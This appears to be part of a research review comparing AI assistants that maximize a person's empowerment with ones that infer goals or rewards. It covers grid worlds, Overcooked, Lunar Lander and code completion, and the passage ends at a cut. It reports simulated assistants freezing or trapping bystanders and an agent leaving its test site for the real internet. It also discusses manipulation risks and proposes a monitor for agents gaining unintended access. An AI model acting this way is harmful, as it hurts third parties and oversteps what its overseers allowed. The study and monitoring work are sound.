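Suppose someone has 1,000 dollars, which grows by 5% a year, and they benefit only from what they spend within 50 years. With a yearly discount factor of 0.99, their best plan is to save for 49 years and spend about 10,900 dollars in the fiftieth. An assistant that maximizes the person's power, as measured by their money, saves in all 50 years. The person gets no benefit from this plan, even though it matches the best one in 49 of the 50 years.

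Charlie Steiner objected in the comments that an AI that maximized only his power would oppose the things he wants power for, because they use it up. It might even try to turn him into someone who wants power for its own sake. Cannell replied that an AI maximizing someone's long-term empowerment has no incentive to change their long-term goals. But he accepted that empowerment always favours the long term over immediate pleasures such as an expensive meal, and proposed using learned human values for the short term, which is why his title says "almost".

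Other commenters described choices to give up control, such as taking a submarine trip or letting oneself be tied to a tree in a protest. Cannell answered that the submarine trip exchanges money for knowledge and a story to tell friends, which are also forms of power. This answer makes his claim harder to refute but less useful to a designer. If every satisfaction counts as power, someone has to decide how much power each one is worth, which is close to learning the person's values.

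The hardest case was a person who, after centuries of good life, decides to die. Cannell agreed that an AI maximizing only that person's empowerment would never favor that choice. He later argued that an ideal AI would also prevent suicide, since most suicidal people would choose relief from their suffering if they could. Another commenter replied that several countries permit euthanasia and that it can be the right choice.

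Steven Byrnes asked how the objective would distinguish an AI that spends Monday gathering resources for someone from one that spends Monday brainwashing them into gathering resources for themselves. Cannell answered that a superhuman AI would find it more effective to create the wealth itself. That answer gives no protection when manipulation works better.

Steven Byrnes and Jacob Cannell also disagree about whether people's drives are drives for empowerment. In *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety* (2022), Byrnes accepts that many of them approximate one. Fear of heights, for instance, helps people avoid injuries that would limit what they can do. But he argues that infants cannot calculate what will empower them, so evolution gave people simpler drives that can fail to empower them in new environments. Cannell responds that infants learn largely from signals of information and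 control, and that the desire for status grows out of these. If Byrnes is right, people want fun and freedom from suffering for their own sake, and an AI that gave them only control would leave out part of what they want.

Cannell expects the values that differ most from empowerment to be the most likely to change as humanity develops. Byrnes replies in a comment on the essay that those values determine what kind of future people would use their power to create. Cannell's proposal to combine learned values with empowerment also requires a cutoff between the short and the long term. Another commenter observed that the assistant will be short-sighted if the cutoff is too short and will hoard if it is too long. For the saver, the assistant has to stop maximizing power in the fiftieth year, and it can learn that only from what the person wants the money for.

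## Which approach did better in direct comparisons?

Three studies have tested the two kinds of assistant side by side in simulated worlds. Assistants that maximize empowerment came out ahead in most of the tests. But none of their rivals was a well-solved assistance game, and one rival did worse than an assistant that acted at random. In all of these comparisons, programs played the people. (Calculations without a named source are again original.)

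### Freeing a trapped person

Du and colleagues compared the two approaches in their grid world of heavy blocks, which only the assistant can move. The simulated person moves greedily towards a goal square. In one setup, two blocks trap the person in a corner. In the other, four blocks surround them in the centre of the grid.

The inference assistant estimated the person's goal and updated that estimate after each of the person's actions. Its list of candidate goals contained two squares including the true goal, two squares excluding it, or every square in the grid. The empowerment assistant had no such list, and the oracle was given the true goal from the start.

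They ran 100 trials with random goals in each condition and counted a trial as a failure if the person hadn't arrived after 1,000 steps. The average number of steps covers successful trials only:

| Assistant | Corner: success | Corner: steps | Centre: success | Centre: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, two candidates with the true goal | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 2.57 |
| Inference, two candidates without the true goal | 92% | 4.51 | 55% | 3.30 |
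| Inference, every square a candidate | 90% | 4.35 | 50% | 2.27 |
| Empowerment, counting end states | 100% | 5.24 | 100% | 4.80 |
| Empowerment, variance proxy | 99% | 8.79 | 100% | 6.71 |
| Oracle | 100% | 4.10 | 100% | 1.91 |

Inference does better than empowerment when it has a short list of possible goals that includes the true one. It then always succeeds, and in the centre it takes little more than half as many steps as empowerment. If the list omits the true goal, inference fails in nearly half of the trials in the centre. It does no better there when every square is a candidate, even though the list then includes the true goal. The 2.27 steps in that row are misleading because they exclude the half of the trials in which the person never reached the goal.

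The failures are the stalemates mentioned earlier, in which the assistant puts a block on the true goal and the person waits beside it without giving new evidence. Inference fails more often in the centre setup, perhaps because there are twice as many blocks and the goals are close to the person. The empowerment assistant avoids these stalemates because it moves blocks away from the person wherever they stand, although with the less accurate variance proxy it also occasionally blocks the goal.

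A better model of the person could have ended the stalemate. Someone who wanted a different square would usually walk towards it, so waiting beside a block is evidence that the goal is under it. Suppose there are 24 equally likely squares, and a person waits beside a block 90% of the time if it covers their goal and 10% of the time otherwise. Each wait multiplies the odds that the goal is under the block by 9. The probability rises from 4% to 78% after two waits and to 97% after three. The assistant can infer this only if its list of possible goals includes the covered square.

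The results with every square as a candidate don't show a limit of assistance games, because the list of candidates was complete and an exact solution with an accurate human model would have done at least as well as empowerment on average. Succeeding half the time in 2.27 steps is worse than always succeeding in 4.8, unless each step of delay reduces the reward by about a quarter.

Whether the extra reliability of empowerment is worth the extra steps depends on how much the person minds waiting. Suppose they receive a reward of 1 on arrival, discounted for each step, and the inference assistant has a list of two goals that is sometimes wrong. If every successful trial took the average number of steps, inference would earn more than empowerment only if the list contained the true goal at least this often:

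| Discount factor | Corner | Centre |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6% | 57% |
| 0.99 | 89% | 95% |

Inference can be the better choice even with an unreliable list when the discount factor is 0.9, because speed matters so much. At 0.99, the list has to be right nearly all the time for inference to be the better choice.

The design of the task also favours empowerment. Goals were random, and a trapped person needs a way out whatever their goal is, so the conditions were close to those in which more control means more expected reward. Du and colleagues chose situations with a trapped person because help matters most there. The experiment doesn't show how the two methods compare when the person can already move freely and some goals are much more likely than others.

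### More blocks and a shared kitchen

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* repeats the block-moving task with 2, 5, 7 and 10 blocks. It compares ESR, the contrastive method that estimates effective empowerment, with four other assistants:

- AvE, the earlier empowerment method.
- The goal inference method from the original experiment, which has access to a model of the world.
- A reward inference method based on the algorithm IQ-Learn, which needs no such model.
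- An assistant that acts at random.

With two blocks, ESR and AvE eventually earned similar rewards, although ESR took longer to learn. With more blocks, ESR earned much more than AvE, which did worse than the random assistant. The two inference methods also failed on all but the easiest version. Myers and colleagues averaged these results over 20 training runs.

The second test used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A program trained to imitate human play prepared the dishes, and the assistant moved ingredients and plates around. In the layout called Cramped Room, they have to pass items through a narrow space. In Coordination Ring, they pass them around a ring-shaped kitchen. Average scores in the three layouts were:

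| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

ESR had the highest score in every kitchen. The margins of error on its scores were 5.4, 0.7 and 4.1 points, from top to bottom. The Coordination Ring result comes from only five training runs, compared with 15 for Cramped Room.

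One recorded game from Coordination Ring illustrates how ESR helps. The assistant waited for the person to put an onion in an empty pot, then added another to the same pot, even though a different pot was nearly full. Myers and colleagues attribute this to the objective, which favours making the person's own actions have an effect. An assistant aiming only to finish dishes might have filled the other pot first.

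### A rival that loses to random play

In Cramped Room, the reward inference assistant scored 30 points less than the random one, and in the other two kitchens it scored about the same. An exact solution to the assistance game could not score worse than random, because acting at random is one of the available policies. Either the inferred reward was wrong or the assistant didn't learn to pursue it well.

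An ambiguous goal probably didn't cause the difficulty, because the game is about preparing dishes, which leaves much less to infer than a world where the goal could be any square. An assistant with a roughly correct reward and enough training should at least stay out of the way. Compared with random play, reward inference and AvE both did worst in Cramped Room, where two cooks can easily obstruct each other. This suggests the assistants got in the person's way, though the scores alone can't confirm it.

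The random assistant is therefore a more useful point of comparison. In Cramped Room, ESR beat reward inference by 52 points, but reward inference scored 30 points below the random assistant. ESR beat the random assistant by 22 points, or 32%. It also beat the random assistant by 21% in Asymmetric Advantages and by 40% in Coordination Ring, though the random assistant's score there was very low. These gains show that ESR helped the simulated cook, but not that it would beat a competent assistant that inferred the reward.

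The choice of empowerment estimator also affected scores more than the choice between maximizing control and inferring reward. In every kitchen, the gap between the two empowerment methods, ESR and AvE, was larger than the gap between ESR and reward inference. In Cramped Room, the gaps were 86 and 52 points, respectively. If Myers and colleagues had tested only AvE, empowerment would have had a lower average score than reward inference in all three kitchens.

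The Overcooked comparison has no oracle, meaning an assistant trained on the true reward, so 91.3 could be close to the best possible score or far below it. Du and colleagues included an oracle in their experiment, which showed that empowerment took 4.8 steps in the centre when 1.91 were enough.

The reward inference method also uses a single estimate of the reward, so it lacks the advantages of remaining uncertain about it. Myers and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they did not test with real people, who may behave differently from the simulated ones.

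### Helping one person at another's expense

An assistant can serve its user well and still harm a bystander, someone it affects but isn't trying to help. Yang and colleagues give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the best meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to plan their work. To study such effects, they built Disempower-Grid, a set of small grid worlds with walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant.

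The user and the bystander each take the shortest available route to their own goal. On arrival, each receives a reward of 1 and a new random goal. Yang and colleagues trained one assistant to maximize the user's empowerment and another to help the user reach their goal, an approach they call goal inference. Neither objective included the bystander. The researchers counted the bystander as disempowered if its empowerment was lower with a trained assistant than with one that acted at random.

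They generated 400 layouts on a 5 × 5 grid, 100 for each set of abilities the assistant might have. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander was disempowered:

| What the assistant can do | Maximizes empowerment | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

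The first two rows describe embodied assistants, each of which occupies its own square. The differences between the objectives in these rows are small enough to be due to chance, but those in the last two rows are statistically significant.

The definition counts any drop in empowerment, however small, so an assistant equally likely to slightly raise or lower the bystander's empowerment would have a rate of about 50%. Most of the rates in the table are close to that, so they don't show that these assistants tend to harm bystanders, but the 96% rate does. Where the rate was 31% or 27%, the bystander had at least as much control in most layouts as with a random assistant.

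#### How the bystander loses control

Yang and colleagues looked closely at some of the layouts where the bystander lost the most. The causes varied with the assistant's abilities:

- An assistant that could only push boxes pushed them towards the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. This happened when it maximized empowerment but not under goal inference.
- An assistant that could also pull boxes made a narrow passage and stood in it until the user came that way.
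- An assistant that could move any box left the bystander trapped in a corner, because the user never needed to go there.
- An assistant that could freeze the bystander did so whenever the bystander tried to move near the user.

Giving the assistant more ability sometimes reduced harm. When it maximized empowerment, the rate fell from 56% to 31% once it could move boxes from anywhere. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant with more ways to help the user is less likely to choose one that happens to hurt the bystander.

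They also offer an explanation for the effect of freezing. Under goal inference, the bystander's movements are noise that can interfere with the user's progress, and freezing the bystander removes it. The empowerment assistant estimates the user's control by simulating a bystander who moves at random, so it already allows for those movements and has less reason to stop them.

If this explanation is right, the low rate depends on how the assistant estimates empowerment. Suppose a bystander's movements send the user to the wrong one of two places one time in ten. Like the unreliable lift described earlier, this leaves the user with 0.53 bits of empowerment. Freezing the bystander would raise that to 1 bit, so an assistant whose simulation included the effect of freezing would have a reason to freeze the bystander.

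In this condition, the random assistant can freeze the bystander and sometimes does, which lowers the baseline for judging the trained assistant. This could explain part of the 27%. It also makes the 96% more striking, because the goal inference assistant left the bystander with less control than an assistant that sometimes froze them at random did.

#### When local losses add up

Yang and colleagues prove a condition under which an assistant must disempower a bystander. It concerns trade-off actions, which increase the user's empowerment over time and reduce the bystander's. The bystander loses control overall if

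η × δ > ε

Here η measures how much more often the trained assistant chooses trade-off actions than the reference assistant, with later actions counting for less. δ is the least the bystander loses from each such action, and ε is the most they can gain from everything else the trained assistant does differently. For example, if the trained assistant chooses 20 more trade-off actions and the bystander loses at least 0.1 bits from each, the total loss is at least 2 bits. If the bystander gains at most 1.5 bits in other ways, they end up at least 0.5 bits worse off.

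The theorem explains why the layout alone doesn't determine whether a bystander loses control, since a narrow passage does no harm unless the assistant chooses to block it. But its conclusion that the total is negative follows almost immediately from its assumption that the losses exceed the gains. The theorem doesn't show which objective will lead an assistant to choose trade-off actions more often, so that has to come from the experiments.

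#### The cost of including the bystander

One possible remedy is to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tested this joint objective in a separate set of 110 layouts, where people had to pick up a key before entering their goal. An assistant that maximized only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them (96%), the same rate as goal inference with freezing. The low rates of bystander disempowerment for the empowerment assistant in the main experiment therefore don't hold in every kind of layout.

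The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also earned more reward, but the user earned significantly less. In one layout the researchers examined in detail, both people were still better off than with a random assistant.

The sum weights the two people equally, and Yang and colleagues note that there is no objectively correct weight to use instead. The assistant also needs to know what actions each bystander can take, which becomes less realistic as the number of bystanders grows. Heitzig and Potham offer an alternative to the plain sum but have not tested it in these layouts.

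### How strong were the rivals?

The goal inference assistant in Disempower-Grid observes the user's goal directly, according to the paper's appendix, so it doesn't have to infer anything. The 96% is therefore not due to wrong guesses, and more accurate inference would not protect the bystander. The user in this world earns reward only by reaching goals, so freezing someone who might get in the way can be the best way to earn it. To discourage freezing, the reward would have to include the bystander's interests or the user's concern for them.

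The study also says little about which assistant was better for the user. For the 400 layouts, Yang and colleagues report how often the bystander lost control, and they show the user's reward only for four sampled layouts. The three studies thus compare empowerment with quite different rivals:

| Study | Main rival | Why it doesn't test a well-solved assistance game |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | An assistant with a belief about the goal | It covers the goal and gets stuck, even with a complete list |
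| Myers and colleagues | An assistant with a single inferred reward function | It does no better than random play in two kitchens and worse in the third |
| Yang and colleagues | An assistant that sees the user's goal | It has no uncertainty to resolve, and the main results concern the bystander |

An assistant that infers goals can do better without solving the whole game. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compares two ways of acting on the same belief about a person's goal. One method samples a goal from that belief and follows the best plan for it. The other, called QMDP, chooses the action that does best on average across the possible goals, weighted by their likelihood. In one example, the fastest plan for the likeliest goal would have put another goal out of reach. The QMDP assistant kept both likely goals reachable,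 although nobody had told it to preserve options.

QMDP is a stronger method than acting on the most likely goal, but it still depends on the assistant's belief about the person's goal. In one problem where the inferred goals were wrong, the QMDP assistant failed, while the assistant that chose goals at random sometimes helped.

QMDP might not have prevented the stalemate in the block-moving task either. It assumes that all uncertainty about the goal will disappear after the next action. An assistant using it would therefore underestimate the risk of covering the goal, because it would plan as if it could move a misplaced block one step later. A planner that accounted for the stalemate would be far more careful. If a square has even a 1% chance of being the goal, covering it for 1,000 steps would add about 10 steps on average, compared with the roughly 5 steps that the empowerment assistant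 needed for the whole task.

### Newer work and a small test case

More recent studies have not compared empowerment with a solved assistance game either. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* compares an empowering language model with a fine-tuned one. Laidlaw and colleagues have shown that a method for assistance games can handle about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, but they did not test it against an assistant that maximizes empowerment.

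Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared measures instead of assistants. In random worlds that last one step, they calculated three things: a person's empowerment, the person's ability to attain possible goals, and how much the person's behaviour would reveal about the goal they were pursuing. The measures were correlated, but they agreed on the best state only about half the time. The researchers had already excluded the two main causes of disagreement, one of which is a wide choice among options that serve no goal. The low agreement doesn't show how much a person would lose by following the wrong measure, because the best states may have been nearly tied.

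*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* solves an assistance game exactly but compares the solution only with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The paper calls its solution "maximally empowering" but doesn't calculate information-theoretic empowerment.

Its block-stacking example, in which goal A needs two side blocks and goal B needs one at the side and one on top, is small enough to do this by hand. The robot has four possible fixed policies. The table uses the paper's rewards and assumes that the two goals are equally likely and that the person knows the robot's policy, makes no mistakes and chooses at random between equally good actions:

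| Robot's reply to a side block | Robot's reply to a top block | What the person can build | Capacity | Effective empowerment | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side | Side | A or B | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 |
| Side | Top | A or two top blocks | 1 bit | 0.81 bits | 1 |
| Top | Top | B or two top blocks | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 |
| Top | Side | B only | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 |

The policy in the top row solves the assistance game and always completes the right structure. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning leads to the bottom row when the robot's initial belief in A is below one third. A robot that maximizes capacity avoids the bottom row but rates the other three equally, because two top blocks count as much as a structure the person wants. If it chose among those three at random, the average reward would be 1.33.

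A robot that maximizes effective empowerment chooses the top row and earns as much as the exact solution. It can do this because the person's behaviour under each policy reflects their actual goals. The robot doesn't need a list of goals, but it needs to observe the person, or a population of people, pursuing both A and B.

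## Do real people do better with an assistant trained to empower them?

Two studies have tried out assistants trained to empower people on real users. In one, 20 people flew a simulated spacecraft with a copilot. In the other, 18 people wrote Python programs with a code-completion tool. The pilots landed about twice as often when the copilot's training included an empowerment bonus, and most of the programmers preferred the empowering tool to its rival. But neither rival explicitly inferred the person's reward, so the studies say little about which of the two approaches serves people better. (Calculations without a named source are again original.)

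### A copilot for Lunar Lander

In Lunar Lander, the player uses a main thruster and two side thrusters to land between two randomly placed flags. The player loses points for crashing, flying off the screen or running out of time. The copilot that Du and colleagues trained receives the lander's position, speed and tilt and the player's last 20 inputs, but not the location of the flags. It learns to estimate the value of each of the six possible thruster settings. It passes on the player's input unless it estimates that the input is worse than the best setting by more than a fixed margin, in which case it takes over.

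Du and colleagues compared two copilots of this kind. Both earned reward for landing at the right site, and one also earned a small bonus, 0.001 times the variance proxy for the player's empowerment. The copilot without the bonus had no list of possible sites, no explicit belief about them and no model of the player. It had to learn from experience how recent inputs relate to successful landings, for example that a player who keeps steering right probably wants to land on the right. Du and colleagues call this implicit goal inference and consider it very difficult.

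The copilot with the bonus saw the same inputs and earned the same landing reward as the copilot without it, so its training encouraged it just as much to work out where the player was going. A NeurIPS reviewer of Du and colleagues' paper pointed out that this looks like a combination of goal-oriented and goal-agnostic assistance. The experiment tests whether an empowerment bonus improves a copilot that is already learning to guess the player's goal, but not whether maximizing the player's control can replace guessing.

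The copilot needs the landing reward. Random actions lead to fewer different positions near the ground, so landing lowers the empowerment bonus. When Du and colleagues set the weight on empowerment too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered.

Before they recruited anyone, the researchers tested the copilots with four impaired versions of a trained pilot. The unimpaired pilot, which knew the landing site, landed 58.2% of the time on its own. The table gives the landing rates of the others, each with the best copilot of each kind:

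| Simulated pilot | No copilot | Copilot without bonus | Copilot with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0% | 5.9% | 9.7% |
| Repeats its last action 85% of the time | 11.9% | 38.4% | 37.3% |
| Takes a wrong action 30% of the time | 11.6% | 8.5% | 30.7% |
| Steers sideways but never fires the main thruster | 0% | 2.8% | 10.8% |

The pilot that repeats its actions gained a lot from having a copilot but nothing from the bonus. Its inputs come too late but still point towards the site, and that may be enough for the ordinary copilot to work with. The pilot that takes wrong actions gained the most from the bonus, and it did slightly worse with the ordinary copilot than alone.

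In the human study, each participant practised alone for 25 games and then played 50 with each copilot, without knowing how the two differed. Because players may improve with practice, Du and colleagues balanced the order of the copilots across participants. Participants landed 17% of the time with the ordinary copilot and 33% of the time with the one trained to empower them, a gain of about eight landings in 50 games. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.0001). The study didn't compare either copilot with unaided play.

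Before they played with participants, the copilots had trained with the simulated pilot that repeats its actions, and they continued to learn during the 50 games. Another reviewer doubted that they could learn anything from so few games. If the reviewer is right, the copilots adapted little to individual players, and the gain came from general help with flying that suited most of them.

Participants' comments fit this explanation. They said the copilot with the bonus made the lander steadier but left them less control over the side thrusters, which most of them could manage. In one recorded game, the ordinary copilot swung the lander left while the player was trying to go right. Du and colleagues see an advantage in getting steady flight without designing a rule for it. However, they didn't test a copilot rewarded simply for flying slowly and upright, which might have helped just as much.

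The survey gives weaker support than the landing rates, which clearly improved. Participants rated seven statements about each copilot on a scale from 1 to 7. With seven comparisons, one may look significant by chance, so Du and colleagues also multiplied each p-value by seven (the Bonferroni correction). Only one difference remained significant. Participants agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55, corrected p = 0.007). They also rated it higher for leaving them sufficient control (4.7 against 3.6), but the corrected p-value was 0.175, so the study does not clearly show that they felt more in control.

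### Stopping where the next choice is open

A programmer may accept a large block of suggested code and then spend time repairing the one part that rests on a wrong assumption. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues try to prevent this by teaching a language model to stop before such points. Their method, Empower, prepares the training examples as follows:

1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
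2. Use a language model to calculate how likely each following token was, given the text before it. A token is usually a word, part of a word or a symbol.
3. Keep the longest continuation whose total negative log-likelihood stays below a threshold η.
4. Train the assistant to write exactly that continuation and then stop.

In symbols, Empower keeps the largest number of tokens i for which

−log₂ P(next i tokens | text so far) < η

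This is the same as requiring the whole continuation to have a probability above 2 to the power of −η. Suppose a programmer has typed the start of a loop, "for i in range(", and the finished program continues like this:

| Next token | Probability of the token | Probability of the continuation so far | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| ) | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.09 |
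| : | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.10 |
| new line | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| if | 0.20 | 0.18 | 2.44 |
| a variable name | 0.30 | 0.06 | 4.18 |

With η = 0.32, the continuation must have a probability above 0.80, so Empower keeps the first four tokens and stops where the programmer has to decide what the loop does. With η = 4, the limit is about 0.06, so Empower also keeps the "if", which is part of that decision. Ellis and colleagues used 0.32 with simulated programmers. They used 4 with real people because participants in a pilot study tended to prefer it, so the tool that real people used had learned to suggest code well beyond the obvious.

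The connection to empowerment is an upper limit. The next token can't carry more information about the future text than its own entropy:

I(next token; future text) ≤ H(next token)

Typing predictable text therefore gives a person little influence over how the program turns out. Suppose a program consists of 90 fully predictable tokens and 10 that each settle a choice between two equally likely options. Someone who types all of it has, on average, 0.1 bits of influence per token. If the assistant supplies the predictable tokens, the person makes the same ten choices by typing only 10 tokens, and has 1 bit of influence per token.

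High entropy doesn't guarantee useful influence, though. A programmer's choice among eight equally likely wordings for a code comment has 3 bits of entropy, but it doesn't change how the program runs.

Empower also estimates the entropy at each point from the one token that the program contains there. If 90% of programmers write one token at some point and 10% write another, the entropy is 0.47 bits, but the estimate is 0.15 bits when the program contains the common token and 3.32 bits when it contains the rare one. With η = 0.32, Empower can keep the common token in a training example but always stops before the rare one. The assistant therefore learns to write the common token for people, including the 10% who wanted something else.

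### Eighteen programmers

Each participant in the study of real programmers wrote a simulation of either a player walking across a grid with lava squares or a keyboard with unusual toggle keys. They worked for 25 minutes without help, then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants in random order. Neither they nor the researcher knew which assistant was which. One assistant was a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained with Empower. The other, Base-20, was the same model without that training, and its suggestions were cut off after 20 tokens.

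| Measure | Empower | Base-20 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per participant | 208 | 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The acceptance rate was 31% higher with Empower, which made 38% fewer suggestions. Of the 18 participants, 14 (78%) preferred Empower. Ellis and colleagues report p = 0.015 for this preference, which matches a one-sided test. A two-sided test, which would also count an equally strong preference for Base-20, gives p = 0.031. The difference in relevance was not significant.

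Empower had a higher acceptance rate than Base-20 but made fewer suggestions, and participants accepted fewer of them in total, about 17 against 21. If accepted suggestions were of average length, participants also kept more than twice as much code from Base-20, and deleted a smaller share of the code they accepted from it, 16% against 22%. These figures are rough, because accepted suggestions may have been shorter than average. But they indicate that people liked Empower because it interrupted them less and left them less to clean up, even though it probably wrote less of the program for them.

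Ellis and colleagues don't report how many participants solved the problem with each assistant or how long they took, so the study shows only which assistant participants preferred. Sharma and colleagues found that approval can be a poor guide to how well an assistant serves its user.

Base-20 was also a weak baseline. It hadn't been trained when to stop, so its suggestions could break off in the middle of a line. Empower's suggestions were also roughly half as long, at 10 to 11 tokens (assuming about four characters per token), and some participants may have preferred them for that reason. To separate these effects from the effect of training for empowerment, the study would have needed an assistant trained to write ten tokens and stop.

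### Would a simple length rule do as well?

The experiments with simulated programmers include such an assistant. A larger language model played the programmer and tried to solve 554 competition problems. On each turn it accepted or rejected a suggestion, or finished the program, and could add up to ten tokens of its own. Ellis and colleagues compared Empower with these baselines:

- **SFT-10 and SFT-20:** models trained to write the programmer's next 10 or 20 tokens and then stop.
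- **SFT-RAND:** a model trained on continuations of random length, from 1 to 30 tokens.
- **Base:** the untrained model with no limit on length.
- **Base-10 and Base-20:** the untrained model with its suggestions cut off after 10 or 20 tokens.

The table shows the share of problems solved when Gemma-3-27B-it, a Google model, played the programmer. The columns are the three assistant models. The detailed results omit SFT-RAND for this programmer and Base-20 for every programmer.

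| Method | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empower | 17.8% | 17.6% | 17.0% |
| SFT-10 | 10.1% | 6.2% | 10.1% |
| SFT-20 | 8.6% | 7.0% | 8.8% |
| Base-10 | 9.0% | 6.4% | 6.2% |
| Base | 9.2% | 6.4% | 8.6% |

No assistant with a fixed suggestion length performed nearly as well as Empower here. SFT-10 is the most informative comparison because it learned from the same programs as Empower and differed only in where it stopped. The result suggests that stopping where the code becomes hard to predict helps more than just keeping suggestions short.

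The advantage was less consistent when Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct played the programmer. Empower still had the highest success rate with all three assistant models, but with Qwen3-8B its lead over Base-10 (21.8% of problems solved versus 19.8%) was within the margin of error. This programmer also accepted Base-10's suggestions more often than Empower's, whichever assistant model was used.

To account for effort, Ellis and colleagues scored each correct program as 0.999 to the power of (0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written) and each incorrect one as 0. A correct program that required reading 400 tokens and writing 200 scores 0.87. Empower had the highest average score in all six combinations of programmer and assistant.

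The first version of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* also claimed that Empower raised the success rate by an average of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline. With Gemma as the programmer, the average gains were about 117% over SFT-20 and 109% over SFT-10, and the gains with Llama were smaller. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version no longer includes the 192% figure.

Two limitations make the simulated results harder to interpret. First, Ellis and colleagues don't report how many problems the programmer solved without an assistant. The baselines may have lowered the programmer's success rate by introducing bugs, in which case Empower's advantage could come partly from doing less damage. Second, all the assistants, including the SFT baselines, were trained on programs written by the same model that later played the programmer, which made the programmer easier to predict than a stranger would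 be. The tool in the study with real people also learned from code written by language models.

The experiments also lacked a baseline that used confidence without training. A designer could cut off an ordinary model's suggestion when its probability drops below 0.8. This would use almost the same signal as Empower, which applies a confidence rule to the training data. The experiments show that such a rule can beat a fixed length, but not that the theory of empowerment adds anything to it.

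### Is prediction a form of inference?

Ellis and colleagues describe their kind of assistance as one that doesn't try to infer the person's goal. Yet the prompt they give the assistant includes the instruction to "try to infer what the human wants" to write next. The instruction isn't just a slip in the wording, since what people type depends on what they are trying to do. If b(g) is the probability of each goal given the code so far, the probability of a continuation is

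P(text) = Σ b(g) × P(text | g), summed over all possible goals g

A continuation can be predictable for two reasons, as in this example with two possible goals:

| Continuation | Probability of each goal | Probability of the text under each goal | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| An import line that both goals need | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.95 |
| A line that sorts in ascending order, which only the first goal needs | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.98 and 0 | 0.88 |

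With η = 0.32, Empower can train the assistant to write either line. The import line helps whatever the person wants, while writing the sorting line means guessing that they have the first goal. In the earlier example of a person who wants X or Y, the assistant did best to deliver its guess once its belief was above 0.8, which happens to correspond to a threshold of 0.32. In cases like the sorting line, Empower therefore behaves much like an assistant that infers the goal and acts when it is confident enough.

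It does avoid several requirements of reward inference. The designer doesn't have to list the possible goals, write down a reward function or choose a value of β, and nobody has to rate the suggestions. A language model also gives every text at least some probability, so no goal is ruled out in advance. A wrong guess does little harm in a text editor, where the person can ignore the suggestion and keep typing. A block placed on top of someone's goal, as in the grid world of Du and colleagues, is much harder to remove.

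The pretrained assistant in Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft experiments followed a similar rule, acting only on confident predictions, and it saved the simulated player far less work than AssistanceZero did. One reason may be that many different blocks could usefully come next, so an assistant that waits until it can predict exactly which one the player will place does very little, even if it could choose a useful one itself. No such comparison exists for code, so it is unclear how much help is lost because Empower completes only what it can predict.

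### Measuring influence over text

Empower uses predictability as a stand-in for influence. Song and colleagues estimate effective empowerment in text more directly with an algorithm called EELMA, which uses the same kind of contrastive matching as ESR. They apply it to language model agents, programs in which a language model takes a series of actions such as clicking links on a website.

Text is also harder to work with because many sentences can describe the same situation. An algorithm that counts outcomes treats "located at x=1, y=2" and "at (1,2)" as different places. EELMA first converts each sentence into a vector that reflects its meaning. When Song and colleagues varied the wording in a grid world, EELMA's average error was 0.048 bits, compared with 0.302 bits for counting.

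Without instructions to reason step by step before each action, agents' effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid world and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and their reward fell too. Empowerment and reward were also strongly correlated in three of the four kinds of website in WebArena, a web-browsing test, with rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.94. When Song and colleagues pooled all the websites, the correlation dropped to 0.39, which was still higher than for simpler measures of how varied an agent's behaviour is.

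The exceptions are the most useful results for designers of assistants:

- In online shopping tasks, agents with more empowerment did not earn more reward. Song and colleagues suggest that the agents could already reach the right pages but had trouble reasoning about prices.
- On a copy of the forum Reddit, one agent had high empowerment but performed poorly. In 40% of its attempts, it left the test site and wandered around the real internet.
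- In customer service tasks for a shop, smaller models had more empowerment than larger ones. They made up many invalid commands, which produced many different error messages. All the models failed at nearly all of these tasks.

An assistant that maximized a programmer's empowerment by this measure could fail in similar ways. It could raise the score by writing code that crashes differently for each thing the programmer types. When the hard part of a task is working out what to write, more influence over the text may not help the programmer finish.

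The measure may be better suited to monitoring. In a version of the shopping site's administration pages that required a login, the estimate rose sharply when an agent entered a valid username and password, even though logging in earned no reward. Song and colleagues propose using such jumps to detect agents that gain more access than their developers intended.

### Asking instead of stopping

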